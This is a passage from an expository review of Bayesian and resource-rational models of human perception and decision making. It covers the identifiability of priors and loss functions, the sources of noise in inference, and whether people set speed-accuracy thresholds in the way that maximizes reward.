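3. She chooses the answer $\hat\theta$ with the smallest expected loss, where the loss from an error is $|\hat\theta - \theta|^{p}$.
4. Her hand adds a little noise when she turns the knob.

The exponent $p$ sets how much worse a large error is than a small one. If $p = 2$, the best answer is the average of the tilts she considers possible, weighted by their probability. If $p = 1$, it is the median. As $p$ approaches 0, all errors become equally bad, and she should name the most probable tilt. If $p$ is large, she mostly tries to avoid her worst errors.

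A false belief in this model is a prior that differs from how often each tilt occurs. The loss function represents the observer's values, and the encoding and the noise represent her limited resources. As in inverse rational control, the model assumes that all reasoning after the signal arrives is perfect and uses no resources.

### Where to spend limited precision

The signal has a limited range, which we can scale to run from 0 to 1. The slope of the encoding, $F'(\theta)$, then adds up to 1 over all tilts. A steep slope makes small differences easy to see, but a steeper slope at some tilts means a flatter one at others. The precision at each tilt is the *Fisher information*,

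$$J(\theta) = \frac{F'(\theta)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

and $1/\sqrt{J}$ is roughly the size of the error that the noise causes. If $\sqrt{J}$ is 0.5 per degree, she typically misses by about 2 degrees.

*Efficient coding*, proposed by Horace Barlow in 1961, is the hypothesis that the nervous system distributes this precision as well as it can. In the usual version, this means that the signal carries as much information about the world as possible. When the noise is small and equally strong everywhere, the best encoding uses every level of the signal equally often. This happens when $F'(\theta) = f(\theta)$, where $f$ is how often each tilt occurs in the environment. Natural and built scenes contain more vertical and horizontal edges than diagonal ones, and, as this encoding predicts, people tell near-vertical bars apart more easily than diagonal ones.

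Efficient coding applies resource-rational analysis to the senses. A person who sees diagonal bars poorly need not have false beliefs about them. Her precision is limited, and she does better overall by devoting more of it to the angles she sees most often.

However, the prediction depends on the goal that precision serves. If the goal were to minimize average squared error, the best slope would be proportional to the cube root of $f$, so a tilt eight times as common as another would get only twice the slope, instead of eight times. An analyst who chooses the goal to fit the data is open to Davis and Marcus's objection that the theory doesn't restrict what counts as a constraint.

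### What her answers reveal about her precision

In *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception*, Hahn, Wang and Wei (2026) ask which parts of a Bayesian observer model an analyst can recover from the observer's answers. They allow the encoding and the prior to be any smooth functions, prove their results for small noise, and use simulations to check that the results hold at realistic noise levels.

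The precision is the easy part. The analyst shows two slightly different tilts, $\theta$ and $\theta + h$, many times each, and counts how often the answer to the second is the larger one. In the absence of motor noise,

$$\sqrt{J(\theta)} \approx \sqrt{4\pi}\;\frac{d}{dh}\,\Pr\big[\hat\theta(\theta+h) > \hat\theta(\theta)\big]\Big|_{h=0}$$

Suppose her answers for two bars one degree apart are in the right order 60% of the time. Then $\sqrt{J}$ is about 0.36 per degree, so the noise causes errors of about 2.8 degrees. The formula doesn't include the prior or the loss function because neither changes the order of her answers. Both affect which answer she gives to a signal, but a stronger signal still leads to a larger answer.

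The prior shows up in her average error, or *bias*. With squared-error loss, Hahn and colleagues give it as

$$\text{Bias}(\theta) = \frac{1}{J(\theta)}\,\big(\ln P(\theta)\big)' + \left(\frac{1}{J(\theta)}\right)'$$

where the prime marks the slope. The first term pulls her answers toward tilts she expects, and pulls harder where she sees poorly. The second pushes them toward tilts she sees less precisely. The same amount of noise in the signal corresponds to a larger error in tilt on the imprecise side, so her errors on that side are bigger and don't cancel out.

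If her coding is efficient and her prior is correct, both $F'$ and $P$ equal $f$, and the formula reduces to $-\sigma^2 f'/f^3$. The push away from common tilts is then twice as strong as the pull toward them, so a nearly vertical bar looks more tilted than it is. Wei and the psychologist Alan Stocker used efficient coding in 2015 to explain such "anti-Bayesian" illusions. An analyst who ignored the second term would wrongly attribute to her the false belief that vertical bars are rare.

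An analyst who knows the loss function can solve the formula for the prior. In Hahn and colleagues' simulations, 1,000 answers were enough to recover the prior's basic shape. If the noise is large, the analyst can still recover the encoding but tends to lose the details of the prior.

### How expectations and values trade off

Usually the analyst doesn't know the loss function. Hahn and colleagues prove that if an observer with prior $P_1$ and exponent $p_1$ fits the answers, one with exponent $p_2$ and the following prior fits them equally well when the noise is small:

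$$P_2(\theta) \;\propto\; P_1(\theta)\; J(\theta)^{(p_2 - p_1)/4}$$

(For the loss that treats all errors as equally bad, the exponent to enter is $-1$, not 0.) Combining this with the bias formula shows why. For a general exponent $p$, the second term of the bias becomes $\frac{p+2}{4}(1/J)'$. If an observer strongly dislikes large errors, her estimates therefore shift further toward the tilts she sees poorly, where large errors are likely. Expecting the tilts she sees well to occur more often shifts her estimates back by exactly the same amount.

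Suppose an observer minimizes squared error, expects all tilts equally, and sees vertical bars twice as precisely as diagonal ones, so that $J$ is four times as large. Analysts who assume different loss functions will reach these conclusions about her expectations:

| Loss function the analyst assumes | How often she seems to expect a vertical bar, relative to a diagonal one |
|---|---|
| All errors equally bad | 0.35 times |
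| Absolute error ($p=1$) | 0.71 times |
| Squared error ($p=2$, correct) | 1 time |
| $p=4$ | 2 times |
| $p=8$ | 8 times |

More answers of the same kind would hardly help. When Hahn and colleagues simulated 10,000 answers, models with different loss functions predicted them about equally well. If an observer sees all tilts equally well, however, $J$ is constant, so every row of the table would be 1 and the analyst would learn the observer's expectations without learning her loss function.

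### Why several noise levels help

An experimenter can increase sensory noise by showing the bar more briefly or in lower contrast. Hahn and colleagues prove that answers at two different small noise levels are almost always enough to recover the encoding, the prior and the exponent. The analyst only needs to know that the noise changed, not how large it is. Motor noise doesn't affect the result.

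Testing at two noise levels can usually separate the prior from the loss function. To a first approximation, both terms of the bias are proportional to $\sigma^2$, so doubling $\sigma^2$ doubles the bias at every tilt, whichever combination of prior and loss is true. The combinations differ only in smaller corrections, which matter more as the noise grows. With one noise level, the analyst can usually absorb these corrections by adjusting the prior a little. With two, a single prior has to fit both sets of answers, which is usually impossible if the assumed loss exponent is wrong.

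The evidence lies in small corrections, so detecting it takes many answers and clearly different noise levels. In Hahn and colleagues' simulations, even 40,000 answers at one noise level were not always enough to identify the loss function, and going from one level to four could help more than doubling the number of answers. The method assumes that a shorter glimpse adds noise without changing the observer's prior, loss function or distribution of precision, although simulations suggest that the last assumption can be relaxed somewhat.

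"Almost always" here means that if we picked an encoding and a prior at random, independently of each other, the probability of hitting an exception would be zero. Exceptions could still matter in practice, because the two presumably aren't independent in the brain. Efficient coding ties both to the same environment, and one exception is a very common model of how people judge durations and other magnitudes.

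In that model the encoding follows *Weber's law*, which means that errors grow in proportion to the magnitude, so $F(\theta) = \ln \theta$. The prior is *lognormal*, which means that $\ln\theta$ has a bell-shaped distribution, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. After receiving the signal $m$, the observer's best answer is

$$\ln \hat\theta = v\left[\frac{m}{\sigma^2} + \frac{\mu}{s^2} + \frac{p-1}{2}\right], \qquad \frac{1}{v} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{s^2}$$

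This is exact for the mean ($p = 2$), the median ($p = 1$) and the most probable value ($p = -1$). The belief $\mu$ and the exponent $p$ enter only through the sum of the last two terms, which doesn't depend on the noise. If $s$ is 0.3, someone who expects a typical interval of 800 milliseconds and minimizes absolute error will answer exactly like someone who expects 765 milliseconds and minimizes squared error, at every noise level.

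Hahn and colleagues suggest having people first practice with intervals that cluster around one short and one long duration. People's prior should then no longer be lognormal, and the data should distinguish between the tied explanations. This worked in a simulation, provided that the data included several noise levels, but nobody has yet tried it with people.

### Orientation and time

Hahn and colleagues reanalyzed two published experiments. In the first, by de Gardelle and colleagues, people reproduced the tilt of striped patches shown for 20, 40, 80, 160 or 1,000 milliseconds. The recovered precision was highest for vertical and horizontal patches at all five exposure times, and its pattern across tilts hardly changed with exposure time. This pattern also matched discrimination thresholds from an earlier experiment and the frequency of edges in images of natural and built scenes. The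 match with the images is good evidence for efficient coding, because the image statistics come from outside the experiment. Total precision grew most between 80 and 160 milliseconds and only a little after that.

The loss function was harder to recover. With 2,000 answers from a single exposure time, the log-likelihoods (a measure of how well a model fits) of the best and worst exponents generally differed by less than 5. With 2,000 answers from two exposure times, the gap could exceed 20 if answers were much more precise at one exposure time than at the other. Across all 9,936 answers, a large exponent, such as 8, fit better than the squared error that many earlier studies assumed. The fitted prior was nearly flat, which matches how often each tilt occurred in the experiment.

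On this analysis, the participants' beliefs about the experiment were right. They made errors because their precision was limited and suited to the world outside the laboratory, and because they favored estimates that avoided large errors. Hahn and colleagues suggest that people's expectations may adapt to new surroundings faster than their encoding does. Someone who analyzed a single exposure time and assumed that participants minimized squared error would probably have concluded that they held a false belief. If participants saw vertical patches twice as precisely as diagonal ones, they would have seemed to expect vertical patches only an eighth as often as diagonal ones.

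In the second experiment, Remington and colleagues showed people a time interval and had them reproduce it by pressing a key. The data included only one noise level, and the fitted prior looked lognormal. Models with different loss functions fitted almost equally well. Hahn and colleagues simulated the same experiment with four noise levels, and the loss function remained ambiguous, as the theory predicts.

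All of this assumes that the person is a Bayesian observer, who makes the best use of the information from her senses. Hahn and colleagues advise analysts to simulate answers from the fitted model and check that they show the same biases and variability as the real ones. This check would catch some failures of the assumption. But the analyst measures precision by how well her answers distinguish nearby tilts, so he would probably attribute any precision she loses later, while reasoning, to her vision.

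### Noise or a wrong calculation

Beck, Ma and colleagues (2012), in *Not Noisy, Just Wrong*, argue that much of the variability in behavior does arise later in processing, but that noise isn't the main reason for it. In their example, a politician gets a weekly approval rating from two polling companies, one that asks 900 people and one that asks 100. The best estimate gives the first poll a weight of 0.9, but the politician assumes that the polls are the same size and takes the plain average. If his true rating stays at 60%, the best estimate varies from week to week with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, while his average has a standard deviation of about 2.6. Someone who saw only his estimates might blame the extra variability on noise in his calculation, although he adds none.

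The politician has a false belief about the polls, so his case fits the false-belief account. But Beck and colleagues expect such errors because computation is limited. The real structure of a task like recognizing cars is too complicated for anyone to specify, and even when the structure is simple, the exact calculation can take exponentially long, so the brain has to use an approximate model. They also argue that noise in individual neurons averages out over a large population, but the effect of a wrong weighting remains however many neurons there are.

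Beck and colleagues propose a test of whether imprecision comes from noise in the brain or from approximations in its computations. People would judge the speed of moving dots and of moving stripes, with both carrying equally good information. If the imprecision comes from noise, the estimated noise should be the same for both. If it comes from approximations, the estimate should be higher for the dots, because the visual system's motion detectors probably suit stripes better. Beck and colleagues present this as a prediction and report no result.

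### The same cards twice

*Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality* (Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues, 2016) separated noise in the senses, the reasoning and the final choice. In three experiments, 63 participants saw between 2 and 16 striped patches, or "cards", at about three per second, and then said which of two or three decks the cards came from. Each deck favored a certain tilt, but the tilts varied so much that a single card was weak evidence. The ideal strategy is to add up the evidence from all the cards and choose the deck with the highest total.

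Noise in the final choice enters once per trial, so it should not depend on the number of cards, while noise in seeing or reasoning enters with every card. The participants' departures from the ideal strategy grew almost in proportion to the number of cards, which rules out noise in the final choice as their main source.

If poor eyesight alone explained the errors, people's discrimination thresholds would have to be 19 degrees with two decks and 23 with three, although the cards were of the same kind. A second experiment measured eyesight directly by sometimes asking only about the last card, and the threshold was 2.4 degrees. When Drugowitsch and colleagues fitted noise in seeing, reasoning and choosing together, they attributed 89% of the variability in the first experiment and 96% in the second to reasoning. In the first experiment, noise in reasoning alone would have led people away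 from the ideal choice on about 13% of trials, compared with 2% for noise in seeing and 3% for noise in choosing.

In the third experiment, participants saw each sequence of cards more than once, without being told. A person with a systematic bias should give the same answer each time, while random fluctuations should sometimes change it. About a third of the errors were systematic and two-thirds were random. With two decks, people lost about 30% of the information in each card to random fluctuations alone.

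For this task, noise explains more than wrong calculation does, contrary to what Beck and colleagues expect. But their claim was about complex problems, and adding up evidence from a few tilts is simple. A wrong calculation can also amplify random noise. In one of their simulations, a filter tuned to the wrong stripe width varied 54 times as much as the best filter, although both received images with the same small amount of noise. That variation would count as random in an experiment with repeated sequences.

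Drugowitsch and colleagues think that people were working close to their maximum precision, because accuracy stayed stable throughout the experiment and the models allowed for lapses of attention. But the experiments didn't vary the reward for a correct answer, so we can't tell whether people would have been more precise for a larger reward. In Dean and Neligh's experiment, students who judged the number of red balls became more accurate as the prize rose.

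The systematic errors included a tendency to give later cards more weight. Drugowitsch and colleagues point out that this may be sensible for a noisy reasoner, because the latest cards have passed through the fewest noisy steps. *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction* makes a related argument. If holding a precise belief is costly, with a cost of $\lambda$ per unit of precision, the best affordable belief is

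$$b(\theta) \;\propto\; \big[\text{prior}(\theta) \times \text{likelihood}(\theta)\big]^{1/(1+\lambda)}$$

Each belief serves as the prior for the next observation, so old evidence loses weight at every step. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, evidence keeps less than half its weight after eight more observations. As *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction* acknowledges, someone who falsely believes that the world keeps changing also discounts old evidence in nearly this way, so the two accounts can be hard to tell apart.

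Other experiments also suggest that information is lost after sensory encoding. Yeon and Rahnev (2020), in *The suboptimality of perceptual decision making with multiple alternatives*, found in four experiments that when people choose among several options, most of the information in the sensory signal never reaches the decision. Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference*, asked people to judge the average tilt of an array of striped patches. People allowed for the noise in seeing each patch but were blind to the noise they added by averaging. So a person can have both limited precision and a false belief about that precision.

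### When the prior is on the screen

Experimenters can remove two of the unknowns, the prior and the loss function, by telling people what to expect and fixing what counts as success. Acerbi, Vijayakumar and Wolpert (2014), in *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference*, showed 24 people a row of 100 dots and told them that each dot was a child standing in a courtyard. One child had thrown a ball, and the participants saw where it landed. Longer throws were less accurate. Participants had to move a cursor to enclose the child who had thrown the ball. The row of dots displayed the prior, which changed shape from trial to trial and could have one peak or two.

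The participants used both the dots and the ball but did worse than an ideal observer. On average, they came about as close to the ideal with two-peaked rows as with simple bell-shaped ones. This surprised the researchers, because in earlier experiments people sometimes needed thousands of trials to learn a two-peaked prior from experience. Acerbi and colleagues conclude that people probably have more trouble learning complicated priors than reasoning with them. If so, many errors that look like bad reasoning come from false beliefs that people haven't yet had time to correct, and Hahn and colleagues' remedy for time intervals could take a lot of practice, because it relies on people learning a two-peaked prior.

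Acerbi and colleagues compared 24 models of the remaining errors. In the best one, people misjudge the shape of the displayed prior somewhat, are slightly wrong about how reliable the ball is, occasionally lapse, and above all make random errors in the calculation or the final choice. They ruled out a model in which people draw a single sample from their beliefs and act on it. This doesn't refute Vul and colleagues' theory, because that theory favors a single sample only when acting is quick, and people here had to make a reaching movement. Acerbi and colleagues also show that a noisy calculation and a decision from a limited number of samples lead to almost the same distribution of answers, so the best model could describe either.

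Comparisons like this one separate the method a person uses from how precisely she applies it. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* recommends testing every combination of method and precision, because most earlier studies compared a perfect Bayesian observer only with observers who follow simpler rules. A person who uses Bayes' rule imprecisely would fit neither description well.

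### Should researchers stop asking whether perception is optimal?

Rahnev and Denison (2018), in *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making*, reviewed eight classes of perceptual decisions in which people fall short of the ideal. For example, people adjust their decision criteria too little when one answer becomes more likely, give the wrong weights to different cues, misjudge their own confidence and trade speed against accuracy badly.

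Rahnev and Denison collected other researchers' explanations for suboptimal behavior and related them to four components of a decision: the likelihood (what the signal implies about the world), the prior, the cost function and the decision rule. A person may misjudge how noisy her senses are, as in Herce Castañón and colleagues' experiments, or have the wrong prior. She may care about something other than the score, such as saving effort. Or she may have all of these right but apply a simplified or inconsistent rule. Rahnev and Denison conclude that researchers should stop focusing on whether behavior is optimal and build detailed models that explain it across many tasks.

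In *Credo for optimality*, one of 27 commentaries on the article, Stocker agrees that labeling behavior optimal or suboptimal isn't useful. But he argues that assuming optimality has led researchers to good models, and that they should refine the assumption by adding the brain's real limits. Efficient coding supports his case, because it used the statistics of images to predict where people see precisely. In another commentary, researchers describe how they arrived at a simple network model by asking which behavior earns the most reward per unit of time. The model failed to adjust in one situation, and they later observed the same failure in behavior.

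*LPCD framework* (2019) raises a different objection, that Rahnev and Denison treat the four components as if they were real parts of the mind. The components are useful for calculating ideal behavior, but that doesn't show that people have a separate prior and loss function in their heads. The same caution applies to Hahn and colleagues' results. They prove that an analyst can usually recover a person's prior and loss function if she is a Bayesian observer. If she isn't, the analysis will still return both, and the exponent of 8 for tilted patches may partly describe a shortcut that the model leaves out.

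Wyart (2018), one of the researchers behind the card experiments, recommends measuring how consistently people answer when they see the same evidence again. This separates errors that a better model could predict from errors that no model could. By that measure, about two-thirds of the errors in the card task occurred on trials that no theory of people's priors, loss functions or shortcuts could have predicted.

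## Do people trade speed against accuracy in the way that earns the most?

In the card task, the experimenters decided how much evidence people saw, but outside the laboratory people mostly decide for themselves when they have seen enough. Each extra moment of looking makes a mistake less likely but delays the next decision. The choice between one sample and seven involved the same tradeoff, but here the evidence arrives continuously. In a simple task, researchers can calculate when a person should stop to earn the most, and then ask why people stop at a different time.

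### Gathering evidence up to a threshold

Imagine someone watching a cloud of dots on a screen. Most of them jump about at random, a few drift left or right together, and she has to say which way. The *drift-diffusion model*, the standard description of such quick choices, assumes that she keeps a running total $x$ of the evidence for the correct direction minus the evidence for the other one. It starts at zero and changes by

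$$dx = A\,dt + c\,dW$$

Here $A$, the *drift rate*, is how fast the total moves toward the correct answer on average, $dW$ is a random jolt, and $c$ sets the size of the jolts. She answers as soon as the total reaches $z$ or $-z$, where $z$ is the *decision threshold*. A higher threshold makes her more cautious, so she answers more slowly but is right more often.

Bogacz, Hu and colleagues (2010), in *Do humans produce the speed–accuracy trade-off that maximizes reward rate?*, tested a theory of the best threshold that Bogacz and others had published in 2006. The theory needs only two combinations of these numbers. One is the signal-to-noise ratio $\tilde a = (A/c)^2$. If it is 4 per second, a person who has to answer after exactly one second is right about 98% of the time. The other is the scaled threshold $\tilde z = z/A$, the number of seconds she would take to reach the threshold if there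 were no noise. Her error rate and average decision time are

$$ER = \frac{1}{1+e^{2\tilde a\tilde z}}, \qquad DT = \tilde z\,\tanh(\tilde a\tilde z)$$

Suppose she earns one point for each correct answer. After every answer she waits $D$ seconds for the next cloud, and after an error she waits a further $D_p$ seconds. Seeing the dots and pressing the key take $T_0$ seconds. Her *reward rate* is the share of correct answers divided by the average length of a trial:

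$$RR = \frac{1-ER}{DT + T_0 + D + ER\cdot D_p}$$

If we put in the formulas for $ER$ and $DT$ and turn the fraction upside down, we get the average time she spends per point:

$$\frac{1}{RR} = \tilde z + D + T_0 + (D + D_p + T_0 - \tilde z)\,e^{-2\tilde a\tilde z}$$

This is smallest when

$$e^{2\tilde a\tilde z} - 1 = 2\tilde a\,(D + D_p + T_0 - \tilde z)$$

In this example, the signal-to-noise ratio is 4 per second, there are two seconds between decisions (including the time to see the stimulus and respond), and errors add no extra wait.

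| Scaled threshold | Errors | Decision time (seconds) | Points per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (guess at once) | 50% | 0 | 0.250 |
| 0.2 | 16.8% | 0.13 | 0.390 |
| 0.35 | 5.7% | 0.31 | 0.408 |
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 0.48 | 0.396 |
| 0.7 | 0.4% | 0.69 | 0.370 |

The best threshold is about 0.33. Setting it too high reduces earnings less than setting it too low by the same amount, because raising the threshold lengthens each trial by roughly the size of the increase, while lowering it makes the exponential term, and so the number of errors, grow at an accelerating rate.

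Bogacz and colleagues drew four predictions about people who maximize their reward rate:

1. They use a higher threshold when the delay between decisions is longer.
2. A delay after errors affects their threshold exactly as much as an equally long delay after every answer, because only the sum $D + D_p$ enters the equation for the best threshold.
3. The threshold that best fits their answers and response times equals the one that earns the most.
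4. Their decision times and error rates lie on a single curve:

$$\frac{DT}{D+D_p+T_0} = \left[\frac{1}{ER\,\ln\frac{1-ER}{ER}} + \frac{1}{1-2ER}\right]^{-1}$$

The curve is useful because its formula doesn't include the person's ability, which is unknown. Whether the dots are clear or faint, a person who maximizes reward should be on it. She should decide almost instantly when the task is very easy, and when it is hopeless, since looking longer wouldn't help. She should take longest, about a fifth of the total delay, when she is wrong about 18% of the time.

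### Who earns the most

In the first of Bogacz and colleagues' two experiments, 20 adults judged moving dots in five seven-minute blocks. In the second, 60 adults judged whether asterisks filled more or less than half of a 10-by-10 grid, in ten four-minute blocks. Participants earned one cent per correct answer, and the best earner in each group of 20 won another 100 dollars. The delay between trials was half a second, one second or two seconds, or half a second with an extra 1.5 seconds after errors. The experimenters told participants that the delays varied but not how long they were.

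As predicted, people were slower and more accurate when the delay was longer. But they treated the two-second delay differently from the half-second delay with an error penalty, although that delay and the penalty also add up to two seconds. On average, their thresholds were too high to earn the most. As the curve predicts, their decision times rose and then fell as the error rate increased, peaking at 15–20% errors, but the times were longer than predicted.

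Bogacz and colleagues found that, for the 30% of participants who earned the most, performance lay on the curve almost everywhere. The middle 60% were too slow, and some of the lowest earners took about ten times as long to decide as other people. In the second experiment, the better-earning half had thresholds close to the best in seven of eight conditions and treated the two matched delays alike.

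The best thresholds are by definition the ones that earn the most, so it is not surprising that top earners used them. The match does support the drift-diffusion model, because the calculated thresholds would not have been the profitable ones if people decided in a very different way. Among the better-earning half, the difference in response time between short and long delays appeared within about 20 trials of the start of a block. This is better evidence that they were adjusting to the task, because people who merely happened to have a profitable habit would not have changed it that fast.

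### Fifteen days of practice

*Acquisition of decision making criteria* (Balci, Simen and colleagues, 2010) tested whether the others would catch up with practice. In 13 to 15 daily one-hour sessions, 17 adults judged moving dots for two cents per correct answer. In different blocks, 0%, 4%, 8%, 16% or 32% of the dots moved together. The delay between trials averaged one second.

After about five sessions, people performed close to optimally on the three clearest kinds of dots, and from the tenth session on they earned about 98% of the maximum possible on them. Their accuracy didn't improve much, because they needed less evidence before answering, which raised their error rates, but also saw the motion better, which lowered them by roughly the same amount.

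Participants appear to have used one threshold for all three clear conditions, which hardly reduced their earnings. Balci and colleagues point out that setting a separate threshold for each condition takes effort and requires an estimate of how clear the dots are, so a single threshold may be the better policy once these demands are taken into account. This is a resource-rational explanation, but the experiment didn't measure the effort.

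When only 4% or 0% of the dots moved together, people stayed too slow. At 0% the dots contain no information, so the best policy is to guess immediately, and people earned only 78% of what they would have by doing so. But nobody had told them that some blocks contained no signal. If they believed there was always a direction to find and that trying harder would reveal it, they were acting sensibly on a false belief when they kept looking.

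Balci and colleagues also measured each person's sense of time. Participants saw a blue square turn magenta after a set interval, such as one second, and on later trials they pressed a key when they thought the same time had passed, without counting. People whose presses for the one-second interval varied more were also further from the best performance on the dot task, and this measure alone accounted for 45% of the differences between people. Their timing of two-, four- and eight-second intervals, which were longer than the average delay in the dot task, had no reliable relation to their performance. This is good evidence that timing plays a role, though it comes from only 17 people.

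Including a second measure, the weight each person seemed to give to accuracy, raised the figure to 88%. That adds little, because Balci and colleagues calculated the weight from the same departures it was supposed to explain.

### Guidance, error delays and the pace of the task

Most later studies also found people too cautious. *Optimal or not; depends on the task* (Evans, Bennett and Brown, 2018) summarizes two studies by Jeffrey Starns and Roger Ratcliff in which older adults were further from the best thresholds than young adults. In the second study, published in 2012, older adults were too cautious in every condition and young adults were too cautious in most.

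In 2017 Nathan Evans and Scott Brown tested whether people don't know that they could earn more by hurrying. Some participants learned only whether each answer was right, some also got a summary of their performance after each block, and some got advice on how to improve it. Those with advice came close to the best threshold but were still slightly too cautious. The advice may have corrected a false belief about how to earn the most. Or participants may have preferred being right, and hurried because they took the advice to mean that the experimenters wanted them to.

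Evans, Bennett and Brown suspected that the tasks were part of the problem. When the next trial follows almost immediately, the best policy is very hasty, and people may be unwilling or unable to be that hasty. So they penalized errors with a longer wait. The next cloud appeared within 0.8 seconds of a correct answer but 2.6 seconds after an error. In the example above, an extra 1.8 seconds after errors would raise the best threshold from 0.33 to 0.42. Someone who kept a threshold of 0.4 would go from too careful to slightly too hasty.

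The analysis covered 79 psychology students, who completed 20 blocks online. In the second half of the experiment, their average threshold was close to the one that maximizes reward, but individual students differed widely. A model with too high a threshold best described 24 students, one with too low a threshold another 24, and the reward-maximizing model only 21. None of these models described the remaining 10 well.

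People can also be too hasty on average. Drugowitsch, DeAngelis and colleagues (2015), in *Tuning the speed-accuracy trade-off to maximize reward rate in multisensory decision-making*, reanalyzed an experiment in which seven people judged whether they were moving slightly left or right of straight ahead, using a moving image, physical motion, or both. The three kinds of trial came in random order, and people changed their threshold from one trial to the next. With the clearest images, they were less accurate when they also felt the motion, even though they had more evidence, which a single threshold can't explain. The experiment didn't pay for correct answers, but if we assume each was worth one point to them, all but one data set came within 10% of the best possible reward rate. Their thresholds were still consistently lower than those that would have maximized it.

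Drugowitsch and colleagues attribute the shortfall to incomplete learning. Someone learning by trial and error quickly notices the effect of changing a threshold when that effect is large, but notices slowly or never when it is small. People's thresholds were close to the best values where a poorly set threshold would have reduced earnings a lot, and far from them where it would have reduced earnings only a little. People who can find the best threshold but don't bother when it makes little difference would produce the same pattern.

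Researchers also disagreed about whether an experiment should last a fixed time or a fixed number of trials. A person who answers faster gets more chances to earn when the time is fixed. With a fixed number of trials, she gets the most points by being extremely careful, but she still has to balance speed and accuracy to get the best reward rate. Starns and Ratcliff had found that people came closer to the best thresholds with a fixed time, whereas Evans and Brown had found that they came closer with a fixed number of trials.

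Taylor, Brown and Evans (2025), in *People are at least as good at optimizing reward rate*, note that Starns and Ratcliff told only their fixed-time participants to maximize reward, so the instructions could have caused the difference. They ran three dot experiments with the instructions as part of the design, and analyzed 101, 182 and 58 students. In the first two, participants with a fixed number of trials were at least as close to the best threshold as those with a fixed time. In the third, they told only the fixed-time group to maximize reward and ignore errors, and removed the extra delay after errors. They found moderate evidence that this group came closer to the best threshold, although a simpler version of the drift-diffusion model gave weak evidence that the groups did not differ. Every group in all three experiments was too cautious.

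These results make it unlikely that people are careful because they want to maximize their total points. If that were the reason, the fixed-trial groups would have been far more cautious than the others. People also don't seem to want only to finish, because then they would rush when the number of trials is fixed.

Across the studies, the direction of the error roughly follows the pace of the task:

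| Experiment | Delay after a correct answer (seconds) | Delay after an error (seconds) | Thresholds compared with the best ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starns and Ratcliff, 2012 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Too high in most conditions |
| Evans and Brown | 0.4 | 0.9 | Too high, less so with advice |
| Bogacz and colleagues | 0.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 2 | Too high on average |
| Balci and colleagues | about 1 | about 1 | Close after practice, except with faint dots |
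| Taylor and colleagues | 1 | 1 to 2 | Too high |
| Evans and colleagues | 0.8 | 2.6 | Close on average |
| Drugowitsch and colleagues | about 6 | about 6 | Too low |

The studies also differ in difficulty, pay and practice, so this comparison is only suggestive. But it fits a possibility that Evans, Bennett and Brown mention, that people have a preferred level of caution and don't move far from it. People do adjust, since longer delays made Bogacz and colleagues' participants more careful, but perhaps not enough.

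All these calculations assume that the threshold stays constant during a trial. When easy and hard trials are mixed and a person can't tell which kind she is facing, she earns more by requiring less evidence as time passes, because a slow decision suggests a hard trial. *Of monkeys and men* points out that the reward-rate studies compared people only with the best constant threshold, so it is unclear how close people came to the best policy overall, though the gain from a changing threshold may be small.

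### Why are people too careful?

If the person in the worked example uses a threshold of 0.4 instead of 0.33, she earns 0.7% less than she could, or about one cent in a seven-minute block at one cent per answer. Because excess caution costs so little, a very weak motive is enough to explain it, and several different motives fit equally well. The last column gives the threshold each motive would lead to if the delay fell from two seconds to half a second, when the most profitable threshold would be 0.16.

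| Explanation | What makes 0.4 her best threshold | Her threshold with a half-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| She dislikes errors | Each error feels like losing half a point | 0.24 |
| She overestimates delays | She thinks that two seconds are 3.3 seconds | 0.22 |
| She is unsure of the delay and plays safe | She thinks that two seconds might be as long as 3.3 seconds | 0.22 |
| She can't hold her threshold steady | It lands about 0.13 above or below where she aims | 0.25 |

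The second and third rows assume that her errors in judging time shrink in proportion to the delay. An experimenter who shortened the delay would need very precise estimates to tell these people apart. Only someone who stuck to 0.4 out of habit would stand out, and she would lose about 17% of her possible earnings.

**Dislike of errors.** If people value accuracy for its own sake, a single weight on errors should explain a person's behavior across conditions and remain after she knows the task well. Bogacz and colleagues found that such a weight explained the slower participants' behavior much better than pure reward-seeking did. For the middle 60% of earners, the best fit implied that participants treated an error like losing about half a point, as the table shows. But in Balci and colleagues' experiment, the weight fell until it was no longer distinguishable from zero. A basic preference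 for being right is unlikely to disappear in two weeks, though a wish to look competent to a new experimenter might. Bogacz and colleagues also mention another explanation based on values, that people may take extra care over the current decision because they prefer a reward now to the same reward later.

If people miss the best threshold because they have false beliefs about the delays or their own ability, then practice, feedback and advice should bring them closer to it. People have improved with all three. But Taylor and colleagues warn that fatigue and boredom also make people less careful over time, so a drop in caution alone doesn't prove that they learned. A cleaner test would tell people the true delay, or tell them that a block of dots contains no signal. Balci and colleagues suggested the second test but hadn't run it. If people guessed immediately once they knew there was no signal,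 their earlier persistence must have come largely from a false belief, and if they kept looking, it probably didn't.

**Noisy timing.** A person can know the task perfectly and still judge time imprecisely. Bogacz and colleagues describe two ways this can make a high threshold sensible. In the first, her estimate of the reward rate is noisy, so her threshold varies around the value she aims at. A threshold that is too low reduces her reward rate more than one that is too high, so she should aim above the best value. In the example, if her threshold is equally likely to be 0.15 above or below her target, she earns the most by aiming at about 0.41.

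The second is the *robust threshold* argument by Miriam Zacksenhouse, Bogacz and Philip Holmes (2010). Someone who knows only that the delay lies within some range might want the highest reward rate she can guarantee. For any threshold, her reward rate is lowest when the delay is the longest in the range, so she should choose the best threshold for that delay. She then behaves exactly like someone who falsely believes that the delay is that long, so we can't tell the two apart from their choices in the dot task. We might be able to with a separate test of how she estimates time, if it showed whether her estimates are too long or merely scattered.

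The timing-noise account fitted Bogacz and colleagues' data slightly better than a dislike of errors did, and Balci and colleagues' timing test also supports it. But Drugowitsch and colleagues' participants set their thresholds too low, as did 24 of the 79 students in Evans, Bennett and Brown's experiment. Timing noise may partly explain why some people are too careful in fast tasks, but it can't explain how people set thresholds in general.

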